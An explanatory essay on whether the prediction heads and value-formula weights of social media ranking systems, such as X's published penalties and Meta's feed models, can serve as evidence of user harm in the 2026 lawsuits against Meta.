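# Using an Engagement Optimizer's Own Predictions as Evidence of the Harm It Causes

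## What these systems predict and what would count as harm

An engagement optimizer is software that selects or writes what a person sees next in order to increase behaviour that a company can log, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. This behaviour is called engagement. The feeds of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X all depend on an engagement optimizer, and a developer can train a chat assistant in a similar way, by rewarding replies that a model predicts users will rate highly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as ordinary behaviour on a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. That correlation can fail, because two hours of watch time may mean that someone enjoyed the evening or that they couldn't put the phone down.

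A company that can predict whether a user will like a post can use the same tools to predict whether the user will hide it, report it, or say in a survey that it wasted their time. If the company's own model estimated the probability of such a reaction and the company showed the post anyway, a regulator or court might well want that estimate. What the estimate could establish depends on how the system produced it and on the definition of harm.

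### From candidates to a feed

In a hypothetical example, Ines, who is nineteen, opens a video app in bed at half past midnight. One of the items the app could show her is a two-minute clip called "What I eat in a day", in which a very thin woman she does not follow eats very little.

The app has about a second to decide which posts to show. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers about their own system, reports more than a thousand candidate posts per person for more than two billion people. LinkedIn's first-pass model scores tens of thousands of candidates per request within 120 milliseconds, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (2026). A large model is too slow to score that many items, so a small one narrows them down first. Facebook's small model keeps about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI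 system*, from a pool that already excludes posts the company has flagged for breaking its rules.

A feed in date order, which Facebook still offers, needs no predictions. To order items by how Ines will respond, a company must predict her response to every candidate item, including the hundreds she will never see.

The ranking model supplies those estimates. It usually has many outputs, called prediction heads. Each gives the probability of one reaction, or an amount such as seconds watched, if Ines sees the clip. X released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The description accompanying a later version of the code lists fifteen predicted reactions (X, 2026). Most are welcome, such as likes and replies, but four are objections: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. Facebook's list includes the chance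 that a user will scroll past a post or skip a video.

A head learns from the log of what earlier users did. In LinkedIn's ranking model, which *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes, the unit of training is the impression, meaning one showing of one post to one member. Training starts with three weeks of impressions and continues with daily updates. For each impression the model computes a probability *p* from what the system had on file, and the log supplies the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the member reacted and 0 if not. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no outcome is

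−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* came close to what happened and very large when the model was confident and wrong. Training nudges the model's internal numbers to shrink the average penalty, and the way to do that over millions of impressions is to output something near the real frequency among similar cases. Nobody has to write a rule about teenagers and diet clips. If users like Ines tend to finish such clips, the head for finishing comes out high.

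A head trained this way can therefore forecast only reactions that the app records, and its forecast may depend more on the user than on the item. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers on Instagram's feed, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted probability of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. It gives no figure for reports or hides. If the heads that predict those reactions behave the same way, a high predicted chance that Ines will report the clip could mean little more than that she often reports things.

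The heads also disagree with one another. Lada and colleagues give the case of a user who is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. To get one order out of many predictions, the company uses a value formula. Chen and colleagues write Instagram's as

*s*(*c*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(*c*),

where *c* is the candidate, *p*ⱼ(*c*) is the prediction for reaction *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that reaction. (The deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms.) With invented numbers for Ines and the clip, the sum might run as follows.

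| Reaction | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 0.62 | 0.5 | +0.31 |
| Likes | 0.06 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Comments | 0.01 | 4 | +0.04 |
| Taps "not interested" | 0.02 | −5 | −0.10 |
| Reports | 0.001 | −40 | −0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.27 |

Rare reactions barely affect the score unless their weights are large, which is why the invented weight on reports is so large. Suppose a friend's holiday photo, which Ines will almost certainly not dismiss, scores 0.25. The clip ranks above it. If the weight on "not interested" were −7 instead of −5, the clip would score 0.23 and rank below the photo.

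The prediction is 2% in both cases. Only the weight differs, and the company sets the weights. Instagram tunes its weights through live experiments on users, aiming to improve a few headline metrics, and an engineer can add a term to the formula within hours. Chen and colleagues judged five of the six terms they tested mainly by whether people opened the app more often. An investigator could therefore ask for the probability and the weight separately, and the weight may be better evidence of what the company cared about.

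After scoring the posts, platforms make a few adjustments. Facebook breaks up runs of videos, and X removes spam, violence and gore from the posts it has selected. Then the app shows Ines the clip.

### Predictions, hidden information and research

Suppose someone alleges that the company's system "knew" the clip was bad for Ines. The allegation could rest on any of four things, which differ a good deal as evidence.

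One is an explicit prediction by the ranking model, such as the 2% in the table. It is specific to one user, clip and moment, and the company can store it. But it is a forecast of a tap on a screen, and some taps reveal more than others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes user controls and survey answers as clear, and watch time, likes and comments as ambiguous, since people also comment on things they hate. By that standard, a predicted "not interested" should be given some weight as evidence, and a predicted skip less, because Ines may skip a clip that she would have enjoyed on another night.

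The figure might instead come from another of the company's models, such as an integrity classifier. These classifiers estimate whether content or behaviour is harmful or breaks the rules, so that the company can remove or demote it. X's code, for instance, includes a separate service with classifiers for spam and policy enforcement. Such a classifier might give the diet clip a high score for promoting disordered eating. The score would be the same whether the viewer was Ines or a nutritionist, because it is an estimate about the clip and not about how Ines would respond to it.

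A survey-trained model comes closer to predicting a user's own judgement. The company asks a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, and the model learns to predict how everyone else would have answered. Stray and colleagues describe the method as common in industry but little discussed, and they warn that its outputs are only proxies, which a company must keep checking against real answers. When the model predicts whether a user will later judge an item or a session not worth having, its output is predicted regret. A company can also include such an output in the value formula as another *p*ⱼ, in which case the difference between a survey-trained model and a ranking head is mostly one of engineering.

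A network also contains information that does not appear in any of its outputs. It converts Ines's raw history into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which the heads use to make their predictions. Meta names "an embedding to represent the viewer" among the inputs to one Facebook prediction. If people who are struggling use the app in a distinctive pattern, their embeddings may differ from other people's, even though no head predicts whether someone is struggling. Researchers can look for such a difference with a probe, a small model that they train to predict one property from another model's internal numbers. Until someone does this, there is no such prediction to subpoena, though one might be made from the embeddings.

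Research by employees is also distinct from the system's predictions. Suppose a psychologist at the company surveys young women and writes a memo concluding that diet clips make some of them feel worse. The memo could be much better evidence of harm than anything the ranking model computes, but it is a finding by people about a group, and the psychologist may never have looked at the model. The model's 2% prediction, in turn, is not company research, and it could sit in a log that no employee ever opens.

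### Regret, distress and loss of wellbeing

A prediction of a bad reaction is evidence of harm only if the reaction is related to harm. Researchers measure at least three different things as harm.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as a person's judgement, on looking back, that a different action would have been better. The study followed 21 Android users for a week and asked them for ratings after social media sessions, with 1,445 sessions in the final data. Regret was most strongly associated with a session running past what the person had intended. In a statistical model that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.72 for that gap and 0.18 for session length. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, so most of it can't be explained by some people being more prone to regret than others. The sample was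 small and mostly undergraduate, and participants rated the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so a bad mood could have raised both. Even so, the result suggests that regret is hard to infer from a recommender's prediction heads, because they score one clip at a time and a person may regret an hour of scrolling in bed without regretting any clip in it.

*Effects of expanded adverse childhood experiences* defines psychological distress as a broad range of symptoms that can cause discomfort, suffering or trouble with daily life. A common way to measure it is the Kessler scale, or K6, on which respondents state how often in the past 30 days they felt nervous, sad, restless, hopeless, worthless, or that everything was an effort. *Short screening scales to monitor population prevalences and trends* (2002) introduced the scale for a national health survey in the United States. The cut-off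 is partly a choice. *Sex differences in psychological distress and its risk factors* sets it at 5 points out of 24 for moderate distress, while serious distress starts at around 13. A high score is not a diagnosis. In its guidance on mental health surveys, the OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for official statistics, warns that screening scales of this kind tend to overstate how common disorders are, because they are designed to catch people who may need a closer look.

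Wellbeing is broader still. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective wellbeing into how people evaluate their lives, what they feel, and whether they find what they do worthwhile. The standard single question, from OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Interviewers want a considered judgement that reflects the mood of the moment as little as possible. On this measure, a loss of wellbeing is a lower answer than the person gave earlier, or than they would have given without the app. Stray and colleagues note that there is little agreement on how to define wellbeing.

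These measures cover very different periods. The periods for the depression and anxiety scales come from the OECD's *Good practices for measuring population mental health in household surveys*.

| Measure | What it captures | Period covered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-session survey | Regret | One session, typically a minute or two | 1–7 |
| Questions on feelings | Worry, sadness, calm and so on | Yesterday | 0–10 each |
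| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Symptoms of depression and anxiety | Past two weeks | 0–27 and 0–21 |
| K6 | General distress | Past 30 days | 0–24 |
| Life satisfaction | Evaluation of one's life | "These days" | 0–10 |

A head that forecasts a tap on "not interested" predicts an event only seconds away. At best, this is close to predicting regret, and it is far from predicting a month of distress. An app's ordinary logs contain no K6 scores, so a head trained on them has no measure of a month's distress to learn from. The measures can also disagree. Ines might be upset by a report on a famine and be glad she saw it. She might enjoy every diet clip, regret none of them, and be less satisfied with her life by the summer.

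### Harm, cause and knowledge

Suppose Ines's K6 score was 4 in January and 14 in May, and the app showed her several hundred diet clips in between. Her lawyer could try to prove that harm occurred, that the system caused it, or that the company knew about it.

The two scores are the evidence of whether harm occurred, preferably supported by a clinician's assessment. The predictions add little, because Ines could have a 2% chance of a bad reaction and still watch happily to the end. When users do object, the company can count the objections in its log without a model. Predictions would help where nobody observed the outcome, as with the great majority of users, whom no survey reached, provided that the model's percentages match real frequencies.

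Showing that the system caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Ines had exams that spring, and she might have searched for the clips herself. Stray and colleagues point out that most studies of social media and wellbeing were not designed to separate the effect of algorithmic selection from the effects of everything else on the platform. A holdout, which is a randomly chosen group of users who go without the ranking system, would allow the comparison. A prediction head does not provide it, because it estimates what happens after Ines sees the clip but not what would have happened if she hadn't seen it. Chen and colleagues subtract the viewer's habitual rate from a prediction to isolate what the post adds, and they still say that the result "makes no causal claim".

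Nobody learns anything when a server multiplies 0.02 by −5 and discards the product. But people at the company decided to log the "not interested" tap, built a head to predict it and gave it a negative weight, so they plainly knew that some users object and that a model can predict roughly which ones. That is much less than knowing that months of such clips would raise a nineteen-year-old's distress score from 4 to 14. The company might have known that from the psychologist's memo even if the ranking model contained no trace of it. Ines might also have been ill before she installed the app, in which case the company could have known about a harm that its system did not cause.

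## Three views of what the predictions prove

Meta spent much of 2026 in court, arguing about whether its apps caused harm and what it knew. New Mexico sued it over teenagers' mental health and sexual exploitation on its apps. A large group of states brought a federal case in Oakland, California, and settled in August for roughly $18 billion. The privacy group EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), wrote that the states "relied heavily" on Meta's internal research and communications.

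The two sides therefore argued mostly about surveys, memos and emails as evidence. When they did dispute a model's predictions, those predictions were about users' ages. A lawyer could extend their arguments to the prediction that Ines has a 2% chance of tapping "not interested", but would need extra premises, some of which are doubtful.

### Strong evidence

State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and former employees have argued that Meta's own records show what it knew. Applied to a ranking model, their argument would run like this:

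1. Before the app shows anyone anything, the ranking model estimates how that person will react. Some of the estimates concern bad reactions. They cover every exposure, whereas a survey reaches a small sample.
2. The model made each estimate at the time, for business reasons, so nobody tailored it to a lawsuit.
3. The company trusts these estimates enough to earn its money with them. It cannot turn round in court and call them guesswork.
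4. The company also chose the weights, and under those weights the app showed the item anyway.
5. So the estimates are strong evidence that the company could foresee the harm and went ahead.

Testimony in New Mexico supports the claim about coverage, at least for welcome reactions. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the state's First Judicial District Court relied on Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, who said that the data Meta collects lets its algorithms "predict moment to moment" what a user is most likely to engage with. The judge also found that Meta's apps recommend children's accounts to adult predators when the algorithms predict that engagement will follow. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who later advised Instagram on wellbeing, testified that "the product is very good at connecting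 people with interests", including people whose interest is little girls.

In that example, the company's correct prediction of engagement was damning even without a forecast of distress. A plaintiff may do better to ask what the company predicted people would engage with, and who those people were, than to look for predictions of distress.

Béjar's other evidence concerned what users reported and how Meta rewarded its staff. He helped run surveys of teenagers' experiences on Instagram between 2019 and 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). In Oakland he described several internal studies in which Meta asked users about harmful content and the bad feelings that went with it, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He also testified that performance reviews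 and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, and that "safety was an afterthought", according to Fortune (2026). Meta denied the allegations and said that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his work.

If the people who set the weights in a value formula had the same pay incentives that Béjar described, they would probably set the penalties for objections low. This is an inference from his account, but one document from the New Mexico trial fits it. In a June 2023 research presentation, Meta staff wrote that content ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

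The claim that a company cannot disown a prediction it profits from has a close precedent in the dispute over Meta's underage users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before knowingly collecting data from children under 13. MediaPost's *Meta 'Frequently' Collected Data From Known Children, States Allege* quotes the attorneys general's allegation that Meta's knowledge of such users was "an open secret that is routinely documented". Part of their case concerned "soft-matching", in which Meta's systems predict that two accounts probably belong to the same person. The states argued that if Meta locked an account because its owner seemed to be under 13, and its systems matched that account to a second one, leaving the second account alone was wilful blindness, a deliberate choice not to find out. They had an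 internal document in which an employee wrote that it was "difficult to defend the use of" soft-matching "for advertising purposes" without also using it to manage age. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), left the matter for trial, and the case settled before anyone decided it.

The states had already used model outputs in a simpler way. Their complaint cites estimates from two Instagram models, the Adult Classifier and the Age Affinity Model, to show how many teenagers used the app in each state, according to a court summary on FindLaw. So plaintiffs do treat a company's predictions as evidence about its users. Age is easier to establish than injury, though, because people agree on what it means.

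The argument is weakest where it infers that the predictions are accurate because they make money. A value formula multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, so the weight can compensate for an error in the probability. Suppose the "not interested" head gave the diet clip 4% when the true rate was 2%. A weight of −2.5 instead of −5 would keep the contribution at −0.10 and leave the feed unchanged. Since Instagram tunes its weights by experiment, it could arrive at such a combination without anyone noticing. Healthy revenue is evidence that the scores put posts in a profitable order, but someone has to check separately that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

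Calibrated predictions would be most useful for people at the extremes. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Nathaniel Lubin (2026) argues that small average effects conceal severe harm to an identifiable minority. Lubin, who testified for the state, cites a 2017 email in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, discussed a finding that 1.3% of Americans spent at least 30 hours a week on the app. Mosseri thought this "sounds like a lot". A survey of 3,000 people would reach about 39 such users, while a ranking model scores posts for all of them. But counting hours was enough to find this group, so the predictions would have to add information that the usage log lacks.

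Records that nobody wrote for the public are also useful. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared documents from the American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and found a consistent gap between the companies' safety claims and their internal data. Nobody writes a prediction log to reassure people, although the company still decides what to predict and how long to keep the log.

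### Weak evidence

Meta's lawyers and experts made a different argument, again mostly about documents, ages and scientific studies. A company defending its prediction heads could adapt it:

1. A predicted "hide" is a forecast that someone will press a button. People press it because they are bored, or have seen the post before, or can't stand the author. None of these is an injury.
2. The model learned which reactions tend to go with which users and posts. It never compared people who saw a post with similar people who did not, so it has nothing to offer on cause.
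3. A probability about one person is a suspicion, and a careful company acts on many suspicions that turn out to be wrong.
4. Companies build many of these models in order to show people less of what they dislike.
5. So the predictions show, at most, that the company expected some dissatisfaction and tried to reduce it.

The federal case best illustrates how misleading a tap can be. The states said that a user who changes her date of birth to make herself under 13 has told Meta that she is a child. Meta produced an employee's message reporting that about 70% of the accounts making this change seemed to be involved in fraud. Their owners wanted Meta to delete the accounts along with their history of wrongdoing. The judge pointed out that Meta did not say this about every such account. But if most people who declare themselves to be children do so for some other reason, a person's report of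 a diet clip does not necessarily mean that the clip hurt them.

Meta made a similar argument about its human reviewers. It tells them to "err on the side of" locking an account whenever the user might be under 13, so a lock reflects caution more than a belief that the user is under 13. A company could give the same explanation for an integrity classifier with a low threshold, which flags a lot of harmless content so that it misses less of the harmful content. Meta's expert described soft-matching as a "probabilistic linkage", and Meta said the matches were 99% accurate only in limited situations and were unreliable for a single user.

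Ines's lawyer needs to know about Ines, so a model that is often wrong about individuals won't help much. A regulator, however, may need only a total. If a calibrated model gives each of a million showings a 2% chance of a "not interested" tap, about 20,000 taps should follow, even though nobody can say which showings will produce them. Random errors about individuals largely cancel out in a sum that large, but a consistent bias does not, which is another reason to check calibration.

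In New Mexico, Meta called three experts who testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge found their analysis too restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed the evidence as a whole. Those witnesses drew on the state's survey of young people's health, clinical practice, and experiments in which people cut down on social media. None of this evidence came from a ranking model's predictions, and it would not show that a correlation inside the model is causal, so the judge's finding does little to support using predictions as evidence of harm.

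Meta's claim to good intentions should also be considered. In his opening statement in Oakland, the company's lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that Meta took the dangers to teenagers seriously, tried to reduce them and was honest with the public about what it knew, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture*. Fortune (2026) reports that Mosseri later defended Instagram's safety record and objected to a states' lawyer dwelling on how few teenagers used a feature that encourages breaks. Lubin recalls executives telling the New Mexico court that they use machine-learning models to limit the promotion of illegal activity, though he thinks these measures were too small for the problem.

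The defence is a good one for a "not interested" head, which exists to push posts down. Without it, Ines would probably see more of what she objects to. It would be perverse to penalise X for building a head that predicts blocks and reward a rival that did not build one. But the defence depends on the weight. If the weight were −0.01 instead of −5, the penalty for the diet clip would shrink from 0.10 to 0.0002, and the company could truthfully say that it penalises unwelcome posts even though the penalty changed almost nothing.

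The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which is no ally of Meta's, offers a more disinterested caution. *Long-Term User Value* (2025), its short paper on how platforms should design feeds, argues that platforms may not infer what users value from "ambiguous behaviors" and must base predictions on what people explicitly say they want. The institute wrote this standard for platforms, but it ought to apply to plaintiffs as well.

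The same standard does not rule out a survey-trained model, because it is trained on explicit answers. The institute calls extrapolation from surveys a possible "reasonable alternative" where a platform has no direct answer from a user, and suggests outside surveys of regret as a check. So the objection about buttons is strong against a predicted skip or hide but much weaker against a prediction that Ines would say a clip wasted her time, although the objection about cause applies to both.

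### Useful until somebody uses them

Mike Masnick, a longstanding critic of Meta, accepts that companies learn real things about harm. He objects to what happens when courts get hold of them. He made the case in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), published in the week that juries in New Mexico and California found against the company. His argument about internal documents goes roughly as follows:

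1. Users are safer when engineers and safety teams look for risks, argue about trade-offs and write down their reasoning.
2. In court, the record of that work becomes proof that "they knew and did it anyway".
3. A company that never looked has no such record for a plaintiff to find.
4. Companies will notice this and stop looking.
5. So using the record against them makes everyone less safe.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, quotes Masnick's passage at length, including its claim that company lawyers are learning that "ignorance is safer than inquiry". Masnick is discussing documents and debates among employees there, and does not mention a model's outputs. He also objects to the verdicts on the grounds that features such as autoplay harm nobody without content, and argues that an Instagram made up entirely of videos of paint drying would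 addict no one.

Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* also warns company lawyers that every internal debate over engagement features is now potential evidence. A CNBC article quoted by the blogger Kip Currier said that researchers' work "can become a liability". It also said that OpenAI and Anthropic have since invested heavily in such researchers.

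The version of this view that comes closest to discussing models is a post by rahaeli, who used to run trust and safety at the blogging site LiveJournal. According to the post, which Muffett (2026) reproduces in *…all of the evidence submitted*, all the evidence that Meta knew its product was harmful came from safety research meant "to improve their moderation and detection". Classifiers do most of the detection on a large platform, so the complaint extends fairly naturally to their scores. But some of the evidence did not come from safety research. The evidence in New Mexico included a presentation on how notifications keep teenagers coming back to the app. In the federal case, the states produced an internal document about teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine, with the comment "This presents opportunities for us."

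The dispute about age provides the best evidence that the argument applies to predictions. In a 2020 memo, Meta employees wrote that the company had given less priority to enforcing its ban on under-13s because knowing about such users put it at risk under COPPA, which "incentivizes not knowing". A judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that COPPA also hinders Meta's efforts to train a model to recognise these children, because the law restricts the training data. In the August settlement, the attorneys general gave up certain COPPA claims over the data Meta needs to detect under-13s. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta's promise to build the model depends on that release. After years of suing Meta, the attorneys general thus agreed to protect it legally so that it would make a prediction. But that protection covers the handling of children's data and would not stop a court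 from using a forecast of distress as evidence.

Masnick's argument also assumes that companies can do without the work that produces the evidence. A survey of teenagers' feelings brings in no money, so a nervous lawyer can easily cancel it. A model head that predicts "not interested" helps keep people on the app, and the company would probably lose some users without it. Survey-trained models fall somewhere in between, because they need a steady supply of the answers that worry lawyers.

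Pixel Envy's *A Different Perspective on the ‘Design Choices’ Social Media Company Verdicts*, a reply to Masnick, rejects the idea that companies should be free to do "knowingly harmful things" and leave everyone else to deal with the results. A commenter under Schneier's post argued that a company is liable for a harmful design whether or not it wrote anything down, so a record of honest deliberation might help its defence. Ignorance is also less safe than Masnick suggests, because under the law of wilful blindness a court can treat a deliberate effort to avoid a fact as knowledge of it. It is much less clear that simply never building a prediction head would count as such an effort.

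### Where the views part

X's published code shows that predictions exist for four kinds of objection on one platform. It does not show that any company predicts distress. For the predictions to be strong evidence, an investigator also needs stored outputs that can be matched to a person and a date. If a server computes Ines's 2% and discards it, the system did make a prediction for that exposure, but an investigator cannot use it.

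**Do the predictions track harm that the system caused?** Someone could accept every number in the log and still deny this, because the log doesn't show how users would have fared without the app. Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms* describes a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which Meta scientists did make such a comparison by examining how deactivating Facebook affected people. Those who call the predictions strong evidence have to connect them to a comparison like this, while their opponents have to explain why a court could learn nothing from a calibrated prediction of regret.

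**Do they show knowledge?** Meta argued in the federal case that what some employees believed did not count as the knowledge of the executives who spoke for the company. In response, the judge cited evidence about the executives themselves, including a 2019 email to Mark Zuckerberg about problematic use. Executives probably don't receive logs of predicted hides, so the logs may not show what they knew. Some claims don't require knowledge, such as common-law public nuisance in New Mexico, although the state's public nuisance statute does require it.

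A court can also require a company to act on a prediction without treating the prediction as knowledge. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to demand proof of age from users whom its systems predict to be under 13, and to mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days. Meta had proposed this measure. A similar rule for predicted distress would require the company to check on Ines's wellbeing or change her feed, regardless of what anyone there knew about her.

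**Would the predictions survive use as evidence?** Masnick's prediction about companies could be right for surveys and wrong for ranking heads. Meta denies having curtailed research, and a spokeswoman said the allegation rests on examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) that this denial was untrue. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a trial exhibit in which a Meta researcher reported being told to delete survey answers about emotional impact for "policy/legal reasons". A company worried about its ranking model could keep the head and use its predictions to order the feed, but stop saving copies of them.

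## Do ranking models predict that users will object?

X's ranking models do predict whether users will object, and the company has published enough code to show roughly how much each predicted objection counts against a post. Other platforms disclose much less.

### How X came to publish its penalties

When Twitter, now X, first released some of its code in 2023, its ranking formula already gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called this good for users because they could improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want.

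A large update in September 2025 revealed less about the weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They found 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 in the published files because X supplies the real values when the system runs. With the published values, a predicted report would not have lowered a post's score.

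The files did limit how far each weight could move. X could set the weight on reports anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so a predicted report could count against a post or not at all, but never in its favour. Most of the other weights could be positive or negative. An outsider could therefore tell that X regarded reports as bad without knowing how bad.

The 2025 code also contained an alternative ranking model, Phoenix, which was switched off by default and had 13 outputs. Only one was negative, compared with four in the 2026 code. The difference matters because an investigator could not tell a predicted report from predicted boredom if a single output covered both.

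Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the weights again in January 2026 "for security reasons". Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch, reports that X released them in August, along with much more of the code. Some of the published values are listed below.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
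|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The decimal figures for the penalties come from a marketing agency's blog post, Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), which would be weak evidence on its own. But Social Media Today gives the same penalties in round numbers, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) separately reports that X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5 in August.

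### A post with predicted objections

Suppose Ines also uses X, and one candidate post for her feed is a joke about dieting by a comedian she follows. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the weights are the ones X published.

| Reaction | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.10 | 0.5 | +0.0500 |
| Replies | 0.02 | 5 | +0.1000 |
| Reports | 0.0002 | −234 | −0.0468 |
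| Taps "not interested" | 0.002 | −43.2 | −0.0864 |
| Score | | | 0.0168 |

A real score would include many more reactions than the four in the table. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. But four are enough to show how a post can remain competitive even when the model predicts objections.

If the probabilities are accurate, 100,000 showings like this one would produce 10,000 likes, 2,000 replies, 200 taps on "not interested" and 20 reports. The score is still above zero. Whether Ines sees the joke depends on how it compares with other posts, since the system gathers a few thousand, keeps the best 50 and shows about 35.

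If the predicted chance of a report rose from 0.0002 to 0.0003, or one more report in every 10,000 showings, the total would fall to −0.0066. A negative total would not remove the joke, however. According to JOPR, the code squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts rank below all the others but keep their order among themselves. Separate rules determine whether X may show a post at all.

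Now suppose the joke comes from a friend, and she and Ines follow each other. X adds 15 to the weight on replies for an original post by a mutual follow, which makes it 20. The four probabilities, and so the predicted objections, stay the same, but the score rises to 0.3168, almost nineteen times what it was.

In a weighted sum, a lot of one predicted reaction can make up for too little of another, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility." They are concerned with misinformation, which in their data attracts many quick reactions, such as retweets, and relatively few replies. The same arithmetic applies to objections. In the first version of the joke, a 2% chance of a reply adds more to the score than the predicted reports subtract.

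For a firmer limit, a company could use a gate, which scales down the whole score when one prediction falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Li and Gao tested a gate that requires enough predicted replies and quotes. In their simulation, it cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts by up to about 8%. A similar gate could hold back any post whose predicted chance of a report was too high, however many replies it was likely to get. This extension is inferred from their design, and they did not test it.

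### Why the weights are not a price list for harm

The weights apply to predictions about the viewer, not to the likes and reports that a post has already received. JOPR explains that this is why a claim that spread in August, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. The claim came from dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. If a stranger reports the comedian's joke, X does not subtract 234 points from the joke in Ines's feed, although a wave of reports could still affect future training or a separate moderation system.

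The weights also partly correct for how rare an action is. Both JOPR and Foreground Digital report a comment to this effect in X's code. In the example, a like is 500 times as probable as a report, so despite their very different weights, the like adds 0.0500 to the score and the report subtracts almost as much, 0.0468. "Not interested" subtracts nearly twice as much as a report, though it has less than a fifth of the weight.

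Nobody can tell from the weights alone how harmful X considers a reaction. If a weight is roughly the importance of a reaction divided by how often it happens, a large penalty could mean that X thinks the reaction is very bad, or just that it is very rare. An outsider would need the frequencies to tell which.

The penalties for blocking and muting are hard to interpret as measures of harm. Blocking someone seems the stronger step, yet a predicted block lowers a post's score about half as much as a predicted mute. It would be strange to conclude that X considers a mute twice as harmful. Blocks may be more common, or X's engineers may have found that this combination of weights improved some other metric.

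Changing a weight may also affect the feed less than one would expect. X cut the weight on replies by nearly two thirds, but when Li and Gao put the new weights on replies and quotes into their simulation, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders. The simulation dealt with likes, retweets, replies and quotes, so it doesn't show how the penalties for objections affect the feed, but it is a reason not to treat a large number in a settings file as proof of a large effect.

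This qualifies the earlier suggestion that a weight may be better evidence of a company's priorities than a probability. A weight's sign is informative, as is a decision to change the weight, but we can learn little from its size unless we know how often the reaction occurs and have some test of what the change did.

### From published code to one person's feed

Ines's lawyer would need the prediction for a particular post on a particular night, and the published code doesn't contain it. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running code in the 2025 release depends on something X left out, including the ranking model itself. They also found that production settings can differ between groups of users in an experiment, and that an optional feature, off by default, could vary the weights at random for each user and day. They did not audit the 2026 code, but their findings are a good reason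 to request the settings that applied to Ines that night instead of relying on the public file.

JOPR reports that X's servers can save up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so that a quick refresh of the feed doesn't require a new calculation. Someone suing a year later would need records kept for much longer, and this cache isn't evidence that X keeps them.

An examiner might be able to recompute a lost prediction. X says the model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so if X had kept the model and Ines's inputs from that night, running it again should give much the same probability. X has also released a miniature trained model that anyone can run. Outsiders can use it to study how such a model behaves, but not to recover what the full model predicted for Ines.

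X introduced an "Under the Hood" page for users in August. People who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file showing whether X has attached labels to their account or posts. The file could help the comedian find out whether X was restricting his jokes, but it would not show Ines the predicted chance that she would report one.

### What Meta, YouTube and TikTok disclose

Meta publishes descriptions of its ranking systems with examples of their predictions. One of these, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026), covers posts that Facebook suggests from outside a user's connections. It lists ten predictions, including whether the user will like a post, share it privately, take a screenshot or join a group. Only one, "How likely you are to click 'X' on a post", is plainly an objection. The "X" is presumably the cross that dismisses the post.

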